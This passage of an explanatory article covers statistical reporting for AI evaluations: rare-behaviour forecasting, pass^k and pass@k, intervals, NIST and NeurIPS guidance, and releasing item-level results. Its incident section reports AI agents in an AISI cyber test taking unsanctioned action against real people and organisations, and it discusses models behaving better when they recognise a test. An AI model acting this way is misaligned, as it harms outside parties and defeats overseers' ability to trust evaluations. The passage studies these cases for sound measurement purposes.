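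The second way is extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query will produce a given bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. This makes use of queries that produced no bad output. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe output will usually produce none in a test, just like a query with a 1 in a billion chance, but it is a much stronger warning.

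The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as a test includes more queries. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. If the trend continues, it will be about 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 100 among 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rose predictably enough to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested.

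Such a forecast can be badly wrong if real users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test, or if a few unusual queries are far riskier than the trend suggests. It also needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to get for an agent whose behaviour depends on a long series of actions. An evaluator can check the method by fitting the trend to part of the test results and comparing its predictions with the rest.

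### Turning one incident into a rate

When a severe output turns up, the evaluator needs to know whether it was a fluke. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports usually lack a denominator, such as the number of tasks the system attempted. Without one, the reports can show why systems fail but not how often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had such an incident during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the accompanying technical report, which gives 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. As far as AISI knows, no real-world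 harm resulted. The most serious case, which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, might therefore have counted as harmless on a scale that graded only actual damage.

The 19 instances came from 122 attempts. If each was in a different attempt, 16% of attempts were affected, with a Wilson interval from 10% to 23%. If some attempts contained more than one instance, the share was lower. The most serious case occurred in one attempt, which gives an interval from about 0.1% to 4.5%. These figures cover only two challenges and a permissive setup, so they can't be applied to ordinary use.

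Replaying the scenario many times would give a better estimate of the attack rate and help to test explanations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. It is unclear from the technical report how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. An evaluator could test this by telling the model plainly, in half of the replays, that the target is real and has nothing to do with the test. If the attack rate stayed the same, a failure to recognise that the target was real would be an unlikely explanation.

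Suppose an evaluator replays an incident 50 times and the model repeats the behaviour 20 times. The rate is 40%, with an interval from 28% to 54%, so the behaviour was not a rare event in that situation. The original incident shouldn't count as a 51st attempt, because the evaluator chose the scenario because the behaviour had occurred in it.

The 40% applies only after the situation has arisen. If the evaluator restarted each replay from halfway through the original transcript, the estimate leaves out the chance of getting that far:

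overall rate = chance of reaching the situation × rate in the replays

If one attempt in 200 reaches that point, the overall rate is 0.005 × 0.4, or 1 in 500. Reports of replays should therefore include the starting point of each one.

Replays also have to run in a sealed copy of the environment, and a model may notice the difference. If a newer model attacks less often in the replays than an older one but more often says that it is being tested, some of the apparent improvement may come from recognising the test. Its attack rate in real use could then be higher than in the replays.

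## Choosing what to publish and checking a published report

A report needs only the statistics that help its readers make their decisions, not every one described so far. An evaluator who chooses these statistics before the first run also knows how many runs to do.

### Figures for four decisions

| Decision | Headline figure | Figures to print beside it | What the report can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
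| Which of two models to use | Paired difference with its 95% interval | Both means, both format-failure rates, numbers of items and runs | Ever-pass rates, separate intervals for each model |
| Whether to let an agent work unattended | pass^k, with k set to how often the task recurs | Mean, severity counts, results with reworded requests and tool faults | Ever-pass rate |
| Whether to rely on retries and a checker | pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts allowed | Checker's error rate, attempts per solved item, mean | Always-pass rate |
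| Whether to clear a system for high-stakes use | Upper limit on the rate of severe outputs | Numbers of outputs and items, severity scale, description of the worst output | Ever-pass rate, rank among other models |

In a comparison, printing only the interval for the difference keeps readers from falling back on the overlap test, which is too strict.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomously they act. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a coding assistant, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, but unacceptable if it runs unattended and its output is final. Identical reruns also don't show what happens when a tool breaks or a customer phrases a request differently. Their protocol adds five paraphrases of each instruction and injects tool faults with a probability of 20%. Most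 of the 15 models handled the faults well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. If the agent can hand difficult work to a person, the report should also show whether its stated confidence is lower on the tasks it fails.

With retries, the number of attempts matters as well as the success rate. If the example model tries each item up to five times and stops at the first pass, it solves 80 items in about 199 attempts. About half of those attempts go to the 20 items it never solves. With a limit of two attempts per item, it would solve 76 items in about 134 attempts, which may be a better trade-off.

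High-stakes clearance can require more evidence than testing can supply. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 clean outputs from separate items. A clearance report therefore also has to describe the safeguards that limit the harm a bad output can do.

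### A report table for the worked example

This table covers the worked example, with the 25 unreadable outputs and the severity grades from the two sections on those subjects.

| Figure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66% | 58.5 to 73.5 |
| Standard deviation between runs (range) | 3.2 points (62 to 70) | |
| Pairwise agreement | 80% | |
| Passed on all 5 runs (pass^5) | 40% | 30.3 to 49.7 |
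| Passed on at least 1 of 5 runs (pass@5) | 80% | 72.1 to 87.9 |
| Items passed on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 runs | 20, 0, 10, 10, 20, 40 | |
| Unreadable outputs | 25 of 500 (5%) | |
| Outputs with severity 0, 1, 3 and 10 | 480, 15, 4, 1 | |

The caption could read:

> We ran Model M (version of 3 November 2026) five times independently on each of 100 items, giving 500 outputs. Every run used prompt template 2, temperature 1.0, no tools and scorer version 1.4. The intervals include variation from the choice of items and from repeated runs, so they apply to new items like these. For accuracy on these 100 items alone, the interval for the mean is 63.2% to 68.8%. The 25 unreadable outputs count as failures. If all of them had been right, the mean would be 71% and pass^5 would be 55%. Both pass^k and pass@k use k = 5, the number of runs.

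The row of item counts is the most useful for other researchers. They can use it to compute the pairwise agreement and pass^k for any smaller k, so a very short report could keep it and drop several other rows. A comparison with the second example model would add one more row, showing a difference of 7 points with an interval from 2.5 to 11.5.

### What the official guidance covers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for answering it. Authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. In the worked example, these are 3.2 and 1.4 points for the same five runs. Authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible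 values, such as the 104.6% in an earlier section.

An author can follow all of the guidelines and still mislead readers, because they require a stated source of variation but not necessarily the one that matters for the paper's claim. For example, an interval that covers only run noise would satisfy them even if the paper draws conclusions about new items. The guidelines also don't mention k, unreadable outputs or the number of runs.

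Authors can also answer "No". *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026), a paper on compressing models, did so because its results came from single runs. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) argues instead that 9,142 instances per model give stable estimates without bootstrapping or repeated runs. This is largely right for the overall score, because a single run on that many independent items has a standard error of about half a percentage point at most. But the confidence interval takes one line of arithmetic, so a large sample is no reason to omit it. A large sample also doesn't show which answers would change on a rerun.

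NIST published two relevant documents in early 2026. The first, a draft called AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST announced it in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's advice on reporting, which distinguishes run noise from item noise, suggests publishing item-level results alongside totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

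The Princeton researchers, including Rabanser and Kapoor, object that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement and reports to include each item's variance across runs and the distribution of severity. The objection is sound, although they are promoting their own framework. Someone who cares only about the precision of the mean would stop after two or three runs, which is too few to measure pass^5.

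The second document, AI 800-3, is the report by Keller and colleagues on statistical models. In its summary, NIST says evaluators should define which kind of accuracy they are measuring and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. This fills the main gap in the NeurIPS guidelines. However, both NIST documents focus on capability and accuracy, so they are less useful for deciding whether an agent is dependable enough to run unsupervised.

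In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends choosing the numbers of items and trials to balance statistical power against budget. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents.

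### How often reports include repeated runs

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 672 coding benchmarks and found that the developers of 205 (30.5%) had not repeated their experiments. The number of benchmarks whose developers had repeated them rose from 31 in 2023 to 79 in 2024 and 111 in 2025, partly because there were more benchmarks.

The settings behind a result are missing more often. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 public results. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside group had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings,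 and the outside groups' records contained an average of 16.6%. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the database didn't capture. But the basic settings don't include the number of runs, so even a complete record could describe a single run.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling variation, a limitation noted in the paper. Two evaluators who each ran the example model once would get scores more than 5 points apart about a quarter of the time, so some of these disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs.

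### One reliability index or several figures

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their measures into one index:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Robustness averages three scores, one each for tool faults, changes to the environment and rewording. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency averages three scores that measure how similar the agent's outcomes, actions and resource use are from run to run.

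An index makes a broad trend easier to see than twelve separate charts would. Over 24 months of model releases, this index rose only slightly while accuracy climbed. A fixed formula also stops a vendor from advertising whichever measure looks best.

But the index's weights may not suit the reader. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the index. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for outcome consistency and 0.3 for resource consistency, another scores the reverse, and they are equal on everything else. Their indexes are identical, although the second agent's results change far more often. Rabanser and colleagues accept that weights should vary with use. For example, they note that consistent sequences of actions matter when somebody has to audit the work, but variation may be welcome in creative tasks.

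An index can also hide uneven progress across its measures. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, while outcome consistency improved little. A company that sets a minimum only for the index could therefore approve an agent whose better calibration offset its inconsistent outcomes. It would do better to set a separate minimum for each measure it cares about. The index is more useful to a team that tracks its own system over time and reports the individual measures alongside it.

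### Spending a limited budget

Repeated runs of agents are expensive. The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 213 million for each run of 500 tasks. At that rate, detecting a 2-point difference between two models, which takes nine runs of each, would use 3.8 billion tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

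An evaluator who needs only the always-pass rate can stop testing an item after its first failure. In the worked example, this takes about 315 attempts instead of 500 and still gives exactly 40%. But these attempts can't be used to calculate the mean. About 81% of them would be passes, because the model gets more attempts at the items it does well on.

Another tempting way to save runs is to run every item twice, then use the remaining runs only on items where the two results differ. Two runs of the example model disagree on 20 items on average, so running those items three more times brings the average total to 260 attempts. The table shows the result averaged over every choice of the first two runs.

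| | Five runs of every item | Extra runs on mixed items only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500 | 260 |
| Mean | 66% | 68.4% |
| Always-pass rate | 40% | 56% |
| Ever-pass rate | 80% | 76% |

All three results are biased because some items that passed twice would have failed later, and some that failed twice would have passed later. More runs of the mixed items can't correct this. The evaluator also has to rerun some of the other items, such as a random quarter of the 80 where the first two runs agreed, and count each of those four times. This takes 320 attempts and gives the right answers on average. It is less precise than five full runs because one unlucky item in the sample counts as four.

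Statistical models can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to model how pass rates vary across tasks. Its estimates from 5 attempts per task closely followed a reference based on 80 attempts. The same method can estimate how much performance varies between prompt templates.

Such estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Five runs give direct estimates of pass^1 to pass^5, but many sets of pass rates would match those five numbers and still imply different values of pass^80. Anyone who publishes an extrapolated figure should label it as one and ideally check it by running a random sample of items the full number of times.

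### Checking a report that gives only summary figures

A reader can test some published figures with simple arithmetic.

| Check | Worked example | Possible reason if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score × items × runs is a whole number, allowing for rounding | 0.66 × 100 × 5 = 330 | Dropped outputs, partial credit or unreported runs |
| No run score is below the always-pass rate or above the ever-pass rate | 62 to 70 lies between 40 and 80 | Different items or exclusions for different figures |
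| The mean is at least the always-pass rate + mixed share ÷ runs | 66 is above 40 + 40 ÷ 5 = 48 | The same |
| The mean is at most the ever-pass rate − mixed share ÷ runs | 66 is below 80 − 40 ÷ 5 = 72 | The same |

The last two checks work because a mixed item has at least one pass and at least one failure.

A failed check may have an innocent explanation. A score of 66.3% on 100 items can't come from one complete pass/fail run, but it could come from three runs with 199 passes out of 300, or from one run with 63 passes out of 95 after the evaluator dropped five unreadable outputs. The reader can ask how many runs and items the score covers. Readers can also raise the mean score to the power k. If the result equals the published pass^k, the evaluator probably used the shortcut that treats every item as equally hard.

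The width of a published interval can also hint at how it was calculated. For a score of 66% on 100 items, the coin-toss formula gives 9.3 points either side. An interval that matches this adds no information beyond the score and the number of items. Wang makes this criticism of many tables in the Llama 3 report. With five runs, treating all 500 outputs as independent gives 4.2 points either side. An interval of that width probably comes from pooling the runs by mistake, and a narrower one almost certainly leaves out item noise.

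With only the published figures, a reader can also apply Wang's rule of thumb for the difference between two single-run scores and calculate the 3 ÷ n limit on severe outputs.

### Releasing the results for each item

Summary figures can hide selective retries and cached replies, and they don't allow a paired comparison with a model in somebody else's report.

Wang explains why printing an interval beside each model on a leaderboard doesn't solve the second problem. The uncertainty in the difference between two models depends on how similar their results are on each item. A small gap may be enough to distinguish a model from a closely related one, but a much larger gap may be needed to distinguish it from an unrelated one, so no single interval per model can be right for both comparisons. His study of more than 100,000 pairs relied on item results that other teams had shared. He recommends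 releasing several answers per question, because one answer isn't enough to separate run noise from item noise.

The release can be small. The worked example needs 500 rows, each with an item code, a run number, a result category and a severity grade. Reuel and colleagues use a shared format called Every Eval Ever, which holds summary and item-level results and has converters for several common evaluation programs.

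A table of item codes and results allows paired comparisons without revealing the questions or answers, as long as the codes stay the same from one report to the next. This avoids the main objection, which is that publishing test material lets future models train on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

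Transcripts are harder to release because they usually contain the questions, but they are what a safety reviewer most needs. The Princeton University researchers needed transcripts to identify the wrong charges and refunds mentioned earlier, which accuracy scores could not have shown. An evaluator who has to keep the questions secret can publish the table of results and let outside reviewers read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.
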